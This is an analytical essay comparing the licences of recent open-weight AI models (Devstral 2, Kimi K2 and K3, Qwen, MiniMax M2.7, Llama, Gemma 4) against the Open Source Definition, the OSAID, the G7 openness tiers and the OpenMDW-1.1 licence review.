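Mistral AI released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under what it calls a *Modified MIT License* (2025). The licence begins with the usual MIT grant, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. But under a later clause, "You are not authorized to exercise any rights under this license" if your company's worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also applies to anyone whose employer earns that much. Read literally, it bars an accountant at a large bank from running Devstral 2 at home for a private project, but not a self-employed accountant.

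The clause fails criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups. It doesn't obviously fail criterion 6, on fields of endeavour, because a small firm may use the model in any line of business. A company above the limit can pay for Mistral's hosted service or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral may grant "at its sole discretion".

In its favour, the clause leaves the great majority of businesses with full MIT rights. A start-up can build a product on Devstral 2 and sell it, which it cannot do with XTTS. The excluded firms earn at least $240 million a year and can afford to pay.

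The clause also affects smaller firms. It covers derivatives and combined works "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party", so a start-up cannot sell its product to a large customer to run on the customer's own machines unless that customer gets a licence from Mistral. If the start-up grows past the limit, it loses its rights the following month. Losing rights through growth conflicts with the Free Software Foundation's definition, which requires the four freedoms to be irrevocable as long as the user does nothing wrong.

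Meta's Llama licences set a limit based on users instead of revenue. A company with more than 700 million monthly active users needs a separate licence from Meta, as Forkast notes. Meta counts users across all the company's products on the model version's release date. A company that reaches 700 million a year later keeps its rights, so this clause is much less of a risk to a growing business than Mistral's. In effect, Meta excludes a handful of the largest internet companies, most of which compete with it and can train their own models.

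That makes the clause nearly harmless to everyone else, but criterion 5 has no exception for harmless discrimination. Berkeley's ban on the South African police also violated the criterion, even though the ban had a far better motive.

Meta has also discriminated by region. Since Llama 3.2 in 2024, it has withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. They have no right to work with Llama 4, for example, but may use a product that somebody elsewhere builds on it.

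Meta attributed its refusal to license Europeans to unpredictable European regulation, and a developer who fears liability in one place has a sensible reason not to license there. Under the Open Source Initiative's reasoning on export controls, however, Meta could warn Europeans about their legal position but could not withhold the rights and still call the licence open source.

### Limits on selling access to the model

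The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run it themselves and most will use it through a hosting company. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page is aimed at those companies. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A licensee needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it or an affiliate runs such a business and the group's total revenue has exceeded $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

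The licence places few restrictions on other companies. Its definition of Model as a Service excludes products with K3 built into specific features and the relaying of requests to a model that someone else hosts. Internal use is free at any size, as is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. An insurer with billions in revenue may run K3 on its own servers and build it into an app for policyholders. It would have to show the name "Kimi K3" in the app only if the app had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month.

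The licence is much stricter for hosting companies. Its revenue limit is $20 million a year, whereas Mistral's is $20 million a month, and it counts all of the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the limit "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. A group above the limit needs an agreement for every commercial use of K3. If the insurer bought a small firm that hosts models for others, it would need Moonshot's consent for the policyholders' app as well.

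That consent may be expensive. China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot, in talks then at an early stage, wanted up to 30 per cent of the three companies' revenue from K3 services.

The clause fails criterion 6, because hosting models is a business like any other, and criterion 5, because it exempts small hosts. K3 fails even if one accepts Kyle Mitchell's view that the Server Side Public License, which also targets companies that sell hosted copies, met the definition as written. A host can comply with that licence on its own by publishing its code, but under the K3 licence it has to negotiate, which the Initiative does not allow.

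The clause is easier to defend as a fair bargain than as open source, and Moonshot seems to agree. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such licences, credits the company with consistently calling K3 "open weight" in its own materials and never "open source" (Willison 2026). The G7's typology is stricter and would class K3 as "weights available".

Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next goes further. It defines Model as a Service almost exactly as Moonshot does but sets no revenue limit, so even a one-person hosting business needs a separate licence. Anyone who sells an "AI Work Assistant" also needs one. The licence defines this as a product "primarily designed for AI-assisted coding or office productivity" and gives Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Translation tools and shopping assistants fall outside the definition.

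The licence plainly breaks criterion 6 because it names the field of endeavour it restricts. The restriction also isn't limited to rich companies, because two programmers who build a coding assistant need Alibaba's permission, while a retailer with billions in sales may put the same model into its shopping app without asking.

### Prior written permission

The Chinese developer MiniMax released its M2.7 model in 2026 under a licence that says commercial use is "prohibited without obtaining a separate, prior written authorization from MiniMax" (copy at ScanCode LicenseDB, *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, 2026). The licence defines commercial use with a test close to that of CC BY-NC, whether the use is primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment, and then lists examples, such as charging for a product that relies on the model.

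The list of free uses covers self-hosted personal use, including coding and building applications, and non-commercial research by academic institutions and non-profit organisations. The university lab with a public grant, which the CPML excluded, could therefore use M2.7 for non-commercial research. The MiniMax licence is more restrictive for companies than the CPML, because it has no equivalent of Coqui's permission to test and evaluate. It fails criteria 1 and 6 for the same reasons as the CPML.

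A user on the model's Hugging Face page immediately asked whether writing a commercial application with M2.7 needed permission. Ryan Lee of MiniMax joined the discussion but never settled that question. Lee said that personal use was free and that companies would not necessarily have to pay, but should write in to discuss their plans. Lee also said that people inside MiniMax had disagreed about releasing the model at all, that this licence was the best outcome available, and that a mass backlash would strengthen the colleagues who had opposed the release.

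This is a serious argument, since the only alternative to a bad licence for M2.7 may well have been no licence at all. Lee agreed that MiniMax should not have called the text a "modified MIT license" and had already removed the phrase.

Lee gave quality as the reason for the commercial terms. Other companies had hosted earlier MiniMax models badly, for example by compressing them too much, and users had blamed MiniMax for the poor results. A participant called JoeSmith245 replied that this is a problem for trademark law. MiniMax could let anyone host the model but forbid the use of its name unless the service met stated standards. That remedy would fit the complaint better, and the definitions allow it, since criterion 4 lets an author require changed versions to carry another name.

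JoeSmith245 also claimed that a hobbyist who fixed a Linux driver with M2.7 would make Linux unlawful, because companies use Linux commercially. The MiniMax licence doesn't support this. Unlike the CPML, it has no term on the model's output, and fixing a driver at home is not primarily intended for commercial advantage. The original question is harder. A company that has its staff write paid software with M2.7 almost certainly needs authorisation. An individual who writes paid software with it at home can cite the permission for personal coding, while MiniMax can cite the commercial purpose.

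### Use-based restrictions

MiniMax attaches an appendix of prohibited uses to the same licence, which applies to hobbyists as well as companies. Among other things, nobody may use M2.7 to "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose", to harm minors, or to spread false information with intent to cause harm.

Lists of forbidden uses became common through the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). The BigScience research project chose one of these licences for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and the image model Stable Diffusion was released under another that year. The open versions, known as OpenRAIL, allow commercial use, changes and resale. Users must avoid the forbidden uses, which for Stable Diffusion included giving medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must hold the next user to the same restrictions.

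The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which applied to Google's earlier Gemma models, similarly required anyone who distributed Gemma or a model derived from it to include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" covering the model. Even a developer who had never dealt with Google was therefore supposed to pass the restrictions on.

Every list of prohibited uses fails criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition and the Free Software Foundation's freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The argument for allowing an exception is that a developer knows what its model can do, such as produce convincing medical advice that is sometimes wrong, and can act on that knowledge long before a legislature does. The restrictions also do not affect most users, because few people want to harm minors or deceive the public.

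But many entries on these lists either prohibit conduct that is already illegal almost everywhere, and so add little except a claim for breach of the licence, or exclude an entire field along with its abuses. A ban on medical advice stops a quack selling cures, but it also stops a hospital testing the model under a doctor's supervision. A ban on military purposes covers both a weapons designer and an army's medical corps. The military clause resembles Perens's example of the abortion clinic and its opponents, since people disagree about armies and MiniMax has written one side's view into its licence.

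The K3 licence states that use of the model "must comply with applicable laws and regulations". Because this is a condition of the licence, any illegal use also breaches Moonshot's terms. The Initiative objects to the same effect when a licence incorporates export controls instead of just mentioning them. The objection is weaker here because the K3 clause imports only laws that already apply to the user, but a dissident who used K3 to write banned pamphlets would be breaking the licence as well as the law.

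### Bans on training competing models

Developers also try to stop others from training models on the output of theirs. In distillation, a model learns from another model's answers to a very large number of questions, which can save its developer much of the cost. Databricks, a data company that hosts Moonshot's models, forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build or train anything that "competes with the Kimi Models". Moonshot's K3 licence contains no such ban, so somebody who downloads K3 may train a rival on its answers.

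The analyst firm RedMonk explains in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* that developers who object to distillation usually have to rely on the terms a user accepted, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers distillation. RedMonk adds that many models combine otherwise open licences with limits on training, as a defence against competitors.

Such limits fail criterion 6, because training a language model is a field of endeavour, but like the CPML's bar on training, they do not breach the wording of criterion 9. The developers' best argument is that a model's answers partly give away the means of copying it, as using an ordinary program does not, but the definition has never protected authors from competitors. A compiler whose licence forbade people to write other compilers with it would fail criterion 6 without much debate, although its author would have the same commercial motive.

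Some licences let developers use a model to train others if the new model's name gives credit. Meta's Llama 2 licence barred the use of the model's output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta allowed this provided the new model's name began with "Llama". An earlier MiniMax licence likewise required the name of any model trained with its materials to begin with "MiniMax". Either rule is easy to follow alone, but a developer who trained and released one model with help from both could not comply, because its name cannot begin with both words.

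### Kimi K2 and the duty to show a name

Moonshot released Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added sentence. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, *Modified MIT License*, anyone who uses the model, or anything derived from it, in a commercial product must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on the product's user interface if the product earns over $20 million a month or has over 100 million people using it each month. Everyone else has ordinary MIT rights, and companies above either threshold still need no permission and pay no fee.

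The clause reached the Open Source Initiative's public mailing list for licence discussions within days. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, wrote there in a personal capacity that people on various forums were arguing about the clause, and that some thought it an additional restriction incompatible with the Open Source Definition (Maffulli, 2025, *A new kind of badgeware license?*). He asked for the group's opinion and said he was not requesting a formal review.

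Others disagree about the licence. Willison calls it non-compliant, and RedMonk describes K2 as "importantly not open source", but neither names the criterion it fails. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue that companies use to sort the licences in their software, lists the licence as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* and classes it as "Permissive", the same category as MIT and Apache 2.0.

"Badgeware" is an older term for software whose licence requires users to show the developer's name or logo. Companies that sold web applications began adding such terms to open source licences in the mid-2000s, and the Initiative's reviewers argued over them at length. In 2007 the Initiative approved the Common Public Attribution License, which lets a developer require a prominent display of its name whenever a user starts the program. The Free Software Foundation also accepts that licence as free. The Initiative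 had already approved the Attribution Assurance License, which has a similar rule. A requirement to display a name on screen does not by itself disqualify a licence under either definition.

The threshold is the new element in the Kimi K2 licence. Critics can argue that a duty placed only on large products discriminates against their owners, contrary to criterion 5. Moonshot's measure is less personal than Mistral's or Meta's, because K2's limits apply to the product and not the company. A corporation earning billions may use K2 in a minor product without showing the name, while a small firm with one very popular app has to show it. Still, the owners of large products are a group of persons with a duty that others do not have.

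The reply to the critics starts from the rule that a licence may give some people extra rights on top of the full set of freedoms. If Moonshot had required every user of K2 to display the name, the licence could have been open source, judging by licences approved earlier. If Moonshot had then issued a second licence excusing small products from the display, nobody would have objected, because it would only add permission. The two licences together would have exactly the same effect as the one Moonshot wrote. On this view, large firms still have the full set of freedoms, and small ones have an exemption as well.

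Mitchell's reading of criterion 6 supports the opposite conclusion, because it rules out duties that single out business. K2's duty arises only for "commercial products or services" and partly depends on revenue, so it appears to fail too. The test would then depend on what triggers a duty, however light the duty is. But the developer could reach the same result with two licences, each acceptable on its own. A rule so easily avoided protects users very little, so the argument from extra rights seems better.

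The K2 licence also has a problem unrelated to size. Criterion 10 forbids terms that depend on a particular technology or style of interface, but the licence requires the owner of a large product to display the model's name "on the user interface". It makes no provision for a product without one, such as a service that other programs call automatically, so it is unclear whether the owner has no duty or a duty that can't be met. The Common Public Attribution License avoids this by requiring the display on a graphical interface only if there is one, and Moonshot could have fixed its own wording with two or three words.

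The phrase "used for" is also vague. If a company uses K2 to write part of the code for a popular game, it has arguably used the model for the game, even though players never interact with K2. Moonshot addressed this in the K3 licence, which exempts internal use, meaning any use that does not make the model, its output or its capabilities available to third parties. The exemption may still not cover the game company, because its players receive code that the model wrote.

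The licence for a successor, Kimi K2.5, has the same clause with that model's name in it. A dispute arose in March 2026 when users discovered that Cursor, which makes a code editor, had built its Composer 2 model on K2.5. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The statement did not mention the display duty. Even the mildest threshold clause thus gives the developer something to bargain with, since a large firm that does not want to show another company's name can negotiate for an exemption.

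The K2 licence would probably come close to approval if Moonshot repaired its interface clause and submitted it. The Initiative's reviewers might still reasonably hesitate, because products often combine many components, and large ones would fill up with names if each component required a prominent display. The GNU Project made a similar complaint about the original BSD licence, which required advertisements to acknowledge the software's developers. Richard Stallman once counted 75 such acknowledgements for a single operating system. The Foundation nevertheless classes the original BSD licence as free, but advises people not to use it.

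### One firm under five licences

These terms are easiest to compare in a single case. A firm that sells accounting software earns $25 million a month. It wants to put a model into a new assistant for its customers, which will earn $5 million of that total. Later it wants to sell other developers direct access to the model, so that they can send it any prompts they like. XTTS, the model under the CPML, produces speech instead of text, but this comparison covers only the licence terms.

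| Licence | Putting the model in the assistant | Selling access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Allowed. The firm need not show the name, because the assistant earns less than $20 million a month. | Allowed. The firm must show "Kimi K2" once the service passes $20 million a month or 100 million users. |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed on the same terms, provided no company in the group already sells access to models. | Only after an agreement with Moonshot, which the assistant then needs too. |
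| Devstral 2 | Not allowed. The firm earns more than $20 million a month and has no rights under the licence, even to test the model. | Not allowed, for the same reason. |
| CPML | Not allowed. The firm may only test the model and do non-commercial research with it. | Not allowed, and Coqui no longer sells commercial licences. |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed. If customers receive a copy of the model, the firm includes the licence and any notices. | Allowed. Customers receive no copy, so the firm owes them no notices. |

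K3 gives the most surprising result, because an assistant that the firm had run lawfully for a year would need Moonshot's agreement from the day the firm started to sell access. The firm could avoid this by relaying its customers' requests to a company that already hosts K3, since relaying is not Model as a Service. It could also run the assistant through one of Moonshot's certified partners, which the licence exempts. Either way, another company does the hosting and Moonshot could share in the revenue.

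The ranking also depends on the firm's size. If the firm earned $15 million a month, Devstral 2 would be the less restrictive of the two, because the firm could build the assistant and sell access without an agreement. Its annual revenue of $180 million would still be nine times Moonshot's limit. Below about $1.7 million a month, neither licence would block either step. Of the five licences, only Apache 2.0 allows both steps on the same terms at every size, which is useful to a firm that hopes to grow.

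### Which way developers have moved

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. The K2 and K2.5 licences required only large products to show a name, and the K3 licence added the limit on hosting. The company released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes them as available for independent deployment but does not discuss the licence, so the K3 licence remains the clearest evidence of the direction of Moonshot's licensing.

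MiniMax has moved further in the same direction. A variant of the MIT licence that ScanCode LicenseDB lists under MiniMax's name required only that commercial products of any size display the model's name. M2.7's eventual licence bans commercial use without permission. A user in the Hugging Face discussion linked to a different licence file that was in place six hours before the public release, and called it much more reasonable.

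Mistral has recently released only some of its models under permissive licences. Mistral Large 3 and Small 4 are under Apache 2.0, but Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, has a modified MIT licence with exceptions for companies with high revenue. The Decoder, an AI news site, treated this as a break with the past, although Devstral 2 had excluded large companies four months earlier. Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025) described Devstral 2 and its smaller version as "open-source and permissively licensed", which is true only of the smaller one, under Apache 2.0. Mistral has since deprecated Medium 3.5 and directs users to Mistral Large 4, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026).

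Alibaba is harder to classify. In July 2025, Willison noted that all of that month's Qwen models were under Apache 2.0. A year later, only part of the Qwen3.8 family was. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the version with 27 billion weights kept the permissive licence. Companies that host models or sell work assistants need a separate licence for the largest version, which has 2.4 trillion weights, if their revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 months.

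Yet Alibaba had never before released the weights of a model in its top class, as Qwen points out on the model's page. Outsiders can now download one, with restrictions. Flash-Next brings no such gain in access, and its terms are stricter than the flagship's because they have no revenue limit for hosts. Users on its page asked why it wasn't under Apache 2.0.

Google, by contrast, released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026, replacing the Gemma terms, which restricted use and required the restrictions to be passed on. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, a small fraction of K3's size.

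Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed after years of releasing Llama, and later promised to open it. In August 2026 it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under the Apache licence. According to RedMonk, Meta then announced a newer version before it had released the weights of the first, and promised those soon as well. An Apache licence does little for users until they can download the model. K3, a model with a restrictive licence, became available 11 days after its launch.

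## Definitions of openness written for AI models

Google releases Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle uses the same licence for its OLMo family of language models. Ai2 also publishes OLMo's training text and code, while Google does not publish its training data. The licences don't reflect this difference. The Open Source Initiative wrote a definition in 2024 that takes it into account, and the G7 governments agreed on a set of labels for the same purpose in 2026.

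### Weights, source code and training data

The Open Source Definition requires source code, the form that programmers prefer for making changes. A compiler turns it into the machine code that a computer runs. People can hardly read or edit machine code, so a developer who releases nothing else withholds what others need to change the program easily. Weights look much like machine code in this respect, since nobody can open the file and find the line that causes a particular behaviour.

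Developers who want a politer model usually fine-tune the weights they have, even when they also have the data. Retraining a large model from scratch takes weeks on thousands of processors and would not give exactly the same weights. If the test is what people prefer to work on when they make changes, weights pass it for most changes but not all. Someone who has the weights but not the data and training code can't reliably find out whether a particular novel was in the training data, or build a version of the model trained without it.

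Programmers can usually share source code because they or their colleagues wrote it, but training data is mostly other people's work. A developer may have copied millions of web pages that it has no right to republish, or bought a news archive under a contract that forbids passing it on. Hospital scans also raise privacy questions. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own records, so the developer never holds the data. A definition that required release of the complete training data would exclude a model trained this way, even if the developer wanted to share everything.

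### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024, after about two years of public consultation. The definition covers whole AI systems and adapts the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms to them. For example, the freedom to modify a system includes changing its output.

To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to provide three things:

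- Weights, under terms approved by the Initiative.
- Code, meaning the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. It must carry an approved open source licence.
- Data information, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

To provide data information, the developer must describe all the training data, including data it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the public datasets it used and where to find them, and any data that others can get from a third party, even for a fee.

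Suppose a company trains a speech model on public audiobooks, recordings it bought from a dictation firm, and its own customers' phone calls. To meet the definition, it would have to say where to download the audiobooks and where to buy the dictation recordings. For the calls, it could describe the languages, the speakers and how it filtered the recordings, without releasing them. Another firm would then need its own calls to rebuild the model. Whether the result was "substantially equivalent" would be a matter of judgement, because the definition sets no measure of equivalence, such as a test score.

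The Initiative tested the definition on existing models before releasing it. OLMo met it, as did Pythia, a set of research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although Mixtral had the Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM's developers had been unusually open about their data and code, but its licence forbids certain uses. The Initiative thought the model would probably qualify if they replaced that licence.

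Lawyers also criticised the definition for having only two possible results. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) calls it "take it or leave it" and prefers a case-by-case statement of which components are open and on what terms. Mixtral, which anyone may run and sell, fails the OSAID just as a model that its developer never releases does. The definition is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing between models, though the Initiative meant it to settle only who may use the words "open source AI".

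### The dispute over training data

The Initiative argues mainly that requiring developers to release their training data, rather than a description of it, would shut out fields such as medicine. No model trained on patients' records could then be open source AI, however much else its developer published. The Initiative also points out that people in practice change models without the original data.

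The Free Software Foundation disagreed in the same month. It announced that it was working on criteria for machine learning, and said it could not call a machine learning application free unless all the training data, and the scripts for processing it, respected users in the spirit of the four freedoms. It accepted that developers may have a valid moral reason to withhold data such as medical records. It would still consider the application nonfree, but said that using it could be excusable if it helped to diagnose disease.

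This weakens the medical argument a good deal. A hospital can publish a useful model, and others can use it, without anybody calling it open source. The Initiative's position then depends on the benefits that come with the name, such as public grants or a preference in government purchasing. Those benefits may be real, but they are also why critics want the requirements for using the name to stay strict.

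The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation that supports free software projects, objected a few days after the release. Its policy fellow Bradley Kuhn argued that the OSAID erodes the meaning of open source because it doesn't ensure that the public can reproduce the process of building a system. He also thought it was too early to settle on a definition. The Conservancy had instead described an ideal system for generating code, which gives developers a goal but doesn't certify any existing system.

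The question is more practical for Debian, which must decide which files go into its free archive. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, had written an unofficial machine learning policy that used the name "ToxicCandy" for models with a free licence but training data that is missing or not free. In 2025 Zhou proposed a project-wide vote on a rule that a model without its original training data does not meet Debian's guidelines, whatever its licence. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, before a vote. A strict rule would affect the small trained models that Debian has long distributed, such as those the program Tesseract uses to read scanned text, as well as chatbots.

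Amanda Brock, who heads the British open technology organisation OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who drafted the original Open Source Definition, object to having any second definition, arguing that it weakened the first. Until 2024 the Initiative used the term "open source" only where the developer provided the full source. Now it also uses the term for systems whose developers withhold some of the material used to build them, which gives companies a precedent to cite when they want other exceptions. Perens has argued that the original definition is enough if applied to the data as well as the programs.

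The Initiative's best reply is that the older definition still stands unchanged, and that companies and legislators were already calling models "open source" without an agreed meaning. The European Union had adopted its AI Act, which has exceptions for open source models, four months before the OSAID came out. If the Initiative had waited, Meta's use of the phrase for Llama might have become the usual one.

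That is a good reason for having some definition, but it doesn't show that the definition needed an exception for data. If the original text applied to training data, as Perens proposes, very few models would qualify. That is a problem for an organisation that wants businesses and governments to use its definition now, but it would not have troubled the people who started the free software movement, who had no complete free operating system when they defined the term. The disagreement over data is therefore partly about whether a definition should describe an aim or a category that already has members.

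### The G7's four tiers

The digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) approved their *Vision on AI Openness* in Paris on 29 May 2026. They describe openness as a spectrum and ask anyone who calls a model "open" to state at least which components are available and under what restrictions. Their typology has four tiers, from most to least open:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data**: the weights, the code for running the model, the training code and the full training data, all under an open source licence.
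- **Open Source AI**: the same, except that the developer may replace training data with detailed information about it where sharing is "legally or technically impossible".
- **Open Weights AI**: the weights and the code for running the model, under an open source licence.
- **Weights Available AI**: the weights and the code for running the model, under a licence with restrictions on use, for example commercial or geographical ones.

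Releases in every tier must be free of charge, though neither the Open Source Definition nor the Free Software Foundation requires this. The G7 defines an open source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions", and refers readers to the licence lists kept by the Open Source Initiative and the GNU Project.

According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), its staff spent three months helping to draft the G7's text and taking part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. They drew on feedback they had received about the OSAID. The G7's rule on data is stricter than the Initiative's own, because it allows an exception only where sharing is impossible. The company with the customers' phone calls could probably still use the exception, on privacy grounds. A company that had paid actors to record speech and owned all the rights could not,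 although a full description of those recordings would probably be enough under the OSAID.

The G7 asks for less than the OSAID in one respect, because it requires information only about data that the developer does not release, while the OSAID requires a description of all the training data. Full data is usually more useful than a description, but a few terabytes of text can be hard to study without knowing how the developer chose it.

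The G7 ministers call the typology a "non-binding reference" that leaves national and international rules unaffected, and they encourage members to adopt it as a shared technical reference. A developer that calls a non-commercial model "open weights", as Mistral did with Voxtral TTS, therefore breaks no G7 rule. But a customer or an official can now point to a text approved by seven governments that defines the phrase differently.

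### Four releases compared

The licence and the contents of a release affect its tier in different ways, as four models show.

| Release | Licence | Published besides the weights | G7 tier | OSAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS | CPML | Code to run it | Weights Available | Fails on the licence and the data information |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Code to run it | Open Weights | Fails on the data information and training code |
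| OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Training code and training data | Open Source AI with Open Data, on the usual reading | Meets it |
| Kimi K2 | MIT with a duty to show the model's name | Code to run it | Open Weights or Weights Available | Fails on the data information and training code |

XTTS is the easiest to classify, because the G7 gives commercial restrictions as an example of what puts a model in the Weights Available tier. It would still be in that tier if Coqui had published all of its training recordings. A non-commercial licence fails the Open Source Definition, the Free Software Definition, the OSAID and the requirements of the G7's three higher tiers, however much the developer discloses. The G7's order can look odd, because a researcher who publishes everything under a non-commercial licence ranks below a company that publishes only weights and the code to run them under Apache 2.0, though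 the researcher's release may teach other scientists far more.

Gemma 4's permissive licence lets a business build on the model without asking Google. But the licence covers only what Google chose to release, so the model satisfies neither the OSAID nor the Free Software Foundation's position on training data.

It is unclear whether OLMo qualifies for the top tier. Ai2 offers the model's training text under an open data licence, but much of that text comes from web pages that other people wrote. Ai2 can license its own work in compiling the collection, but not the pages themselves, such as newspaper articles. Read strictly, the requirement for full training data under an open source licence would exclude nearly any model trained on the open web. OLMo would fall to the Open Source AI tier, where Ai2 would have to argue that licensing the pages was legally impossible. It seems unlikely that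 the ministers meant the requirement so strictly, since the top tier would be almost empty.

Kimi K2's category depends on how one reads "without restrictions". The duty to display the model's name doesn't limit what anyone can use it for, so K2 seems to belong with Gemma 4 under Open Weights. But the duty applies only to commercial products, so it resembles a commercial restriction, and the licence is on neither of the lists that the G7 refers to. An official who wanted a quick answer would check the lists and put K2 under Weights Available. A review by the Initiative would settle this, and its review of another licence, under way since August 2026, gives some idea of how that would go.

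### The review of OpenMDW-1.1

A model release may contain weights, programs, datasets and documentation, and licences written for software suit only some of these. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after AI projects, recommends open source licences for code, open data licences for weights and datasets, and Creative Commons licences for documents. Michael Dolan (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, wrote in *For Approval* that academic researchers found it complicated to work out which licence applied to which part. He was submitting the OpenMDW licence, the Foundation's answer to this problem, to the Initiative's review list.

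OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets together. People who pass the materials on must include the licence and any notices of origin. Unlike the CPML, OpenMDW expressly imposes no restriction on a model's output. Nvidia had already used version 1.1 for 19 models when Dolan submitted it. A common licence would also help companies that now have to read a new one for each model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat who later became one of the main critics in the review, told TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the unfamiliar terms and unclear drafting of restrictive model licences create legal risk.

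The dispute is about a clause in OpenMDW 1.1 under which people lose all their rights under the licence if they "file, maintain, or voluntarily participate in a lawsuit" that accuses the model materials of infringing a patent or copyright. People who sue in response to a suit against them are exempt. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause for patents only, as did OpenMDW 1.0. Adding copyright was the only substantive change in version 1.1.

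Suppose a company copies a programmer's MIT-licensed audio library into a speech model's release without the notice that the MIT licence requires, and puts the release under OpenMDW-1.1. The programmer has meanwhile built an app on the model. Writing to the company to demand the notice would not affect the programmer's right to use the model. Filing a suit would end that right the same day, and the app would have to switch to another model or shut down. Suing one of the company's customers over the model would have the same result, because the licence's termination clause covers suits against "any person or entity".

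Pamela Chestek, a lawyer whose objections Dolan quoted and answered at length, thinks the difference between patents and copyright matters here, because a company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists but can infringe copyright only by copying. In her view, the clause protects a licensor from the consequences of its own deliberate act, at the expense of somebody who did nothing wrong. She called this "antithetical to open source principles" and added that open source developers "get exploited enough" already.

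Dolan replied that the clause gives no immunity. The programmer can sue, win damages and even stop the company from distributing the model, and gives up only the use of a model that the programmer claims is unlawful. Dolan compared this with the SCO litigation, in which SCO claimed that the Linux kernel infringed its rights while still distributing the kernel. Anyone who wants to keep a claim can also choose a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT. Dolan added that most other model licences are harsher, such as Llama's, which ends on any intellectual property claim, including claims about output.

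This answers the charge that wronged developers cannot sue, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about what they lose by suing. A programmer who sues over a missing notice may want credit without wanting the model to disappear, so it is consistent for them to keep using it. The loss is also greatest for people who built a product on the model before they discovered the copying. Dolan describes the rights as lost while the suit lasts, but the text says only that they "are terminated" and has no term that restores them.

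The copying is hard to detect. Fleming (2026), in *For Approval*, pointed out that anyone with a copy of a program can inspect it before claiming infringement, but that a model can't be inspected this way. The clause may therefore force developers to give up their rights just to find out in court whether they have a case.

The strongest argument for the clause is that it could protect small teams and non-profit groups, which cannot afford to defend a lawsuit over training. Dolan says that over one hundred such suits are under way in the United States, with news organisations, studios and music labels among the main plaintiffs. He knew of a publisher that had withheld a model solely because of this risk, though he did not name it. The clause might also help with the dispute over training data. In *For Approval*, Chestek replies to a participant who had noted that developers who disclose their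 training data attract lawsuits, and a developer with some protection may be more willing to disclose. However, the clause doesn't require disclosure, so it protects secretive developers equally. It also does little against plaintiffs who have no use for the model, which probably include music labels.

The reviewers also disagreed about which test to apply. Dolan relied on the text of the Open Source Definition, which has no criterion on what may end a licence. He also relied on precedent, above all the Initiative's approval of a licence from the library organisation OCLC that any claim of infringement would end. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, answered that past approvals don't bind the Initiative, and that its rules let reviewers reject a licence that fails to provide "software freedom" even if they cannot name a criterion it breaks. Fontana, a former board member, said the board had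 adopted the software freedom rule because skilled drafters kept arguing that it had to approve anything the ten criteria did not expressly forbid.

Another participant, McCoy Smith, whose message Fontana quoted, said that the Initiative judges AI licences by both the Open Source Definition and the OSAID. Smith asked those who wanted a further test to say exactly how it would work. Chestek suggested asking whether a licence encourages or discourages sharing, which is broad enough to give reviewers a great deal of discretion. The test could also count against Kimi K2, since its display rule might put people off using the model despite having a neat legal defence.

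The review produced most of the 102 messages in the Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026), and one participant reminded the others of the list's etiquette on volume. Chestek was willing to accept the older version 1.0, provided the Linux Foundation made clear that a paragraph on clearing other people's rights imposes no duty on users.

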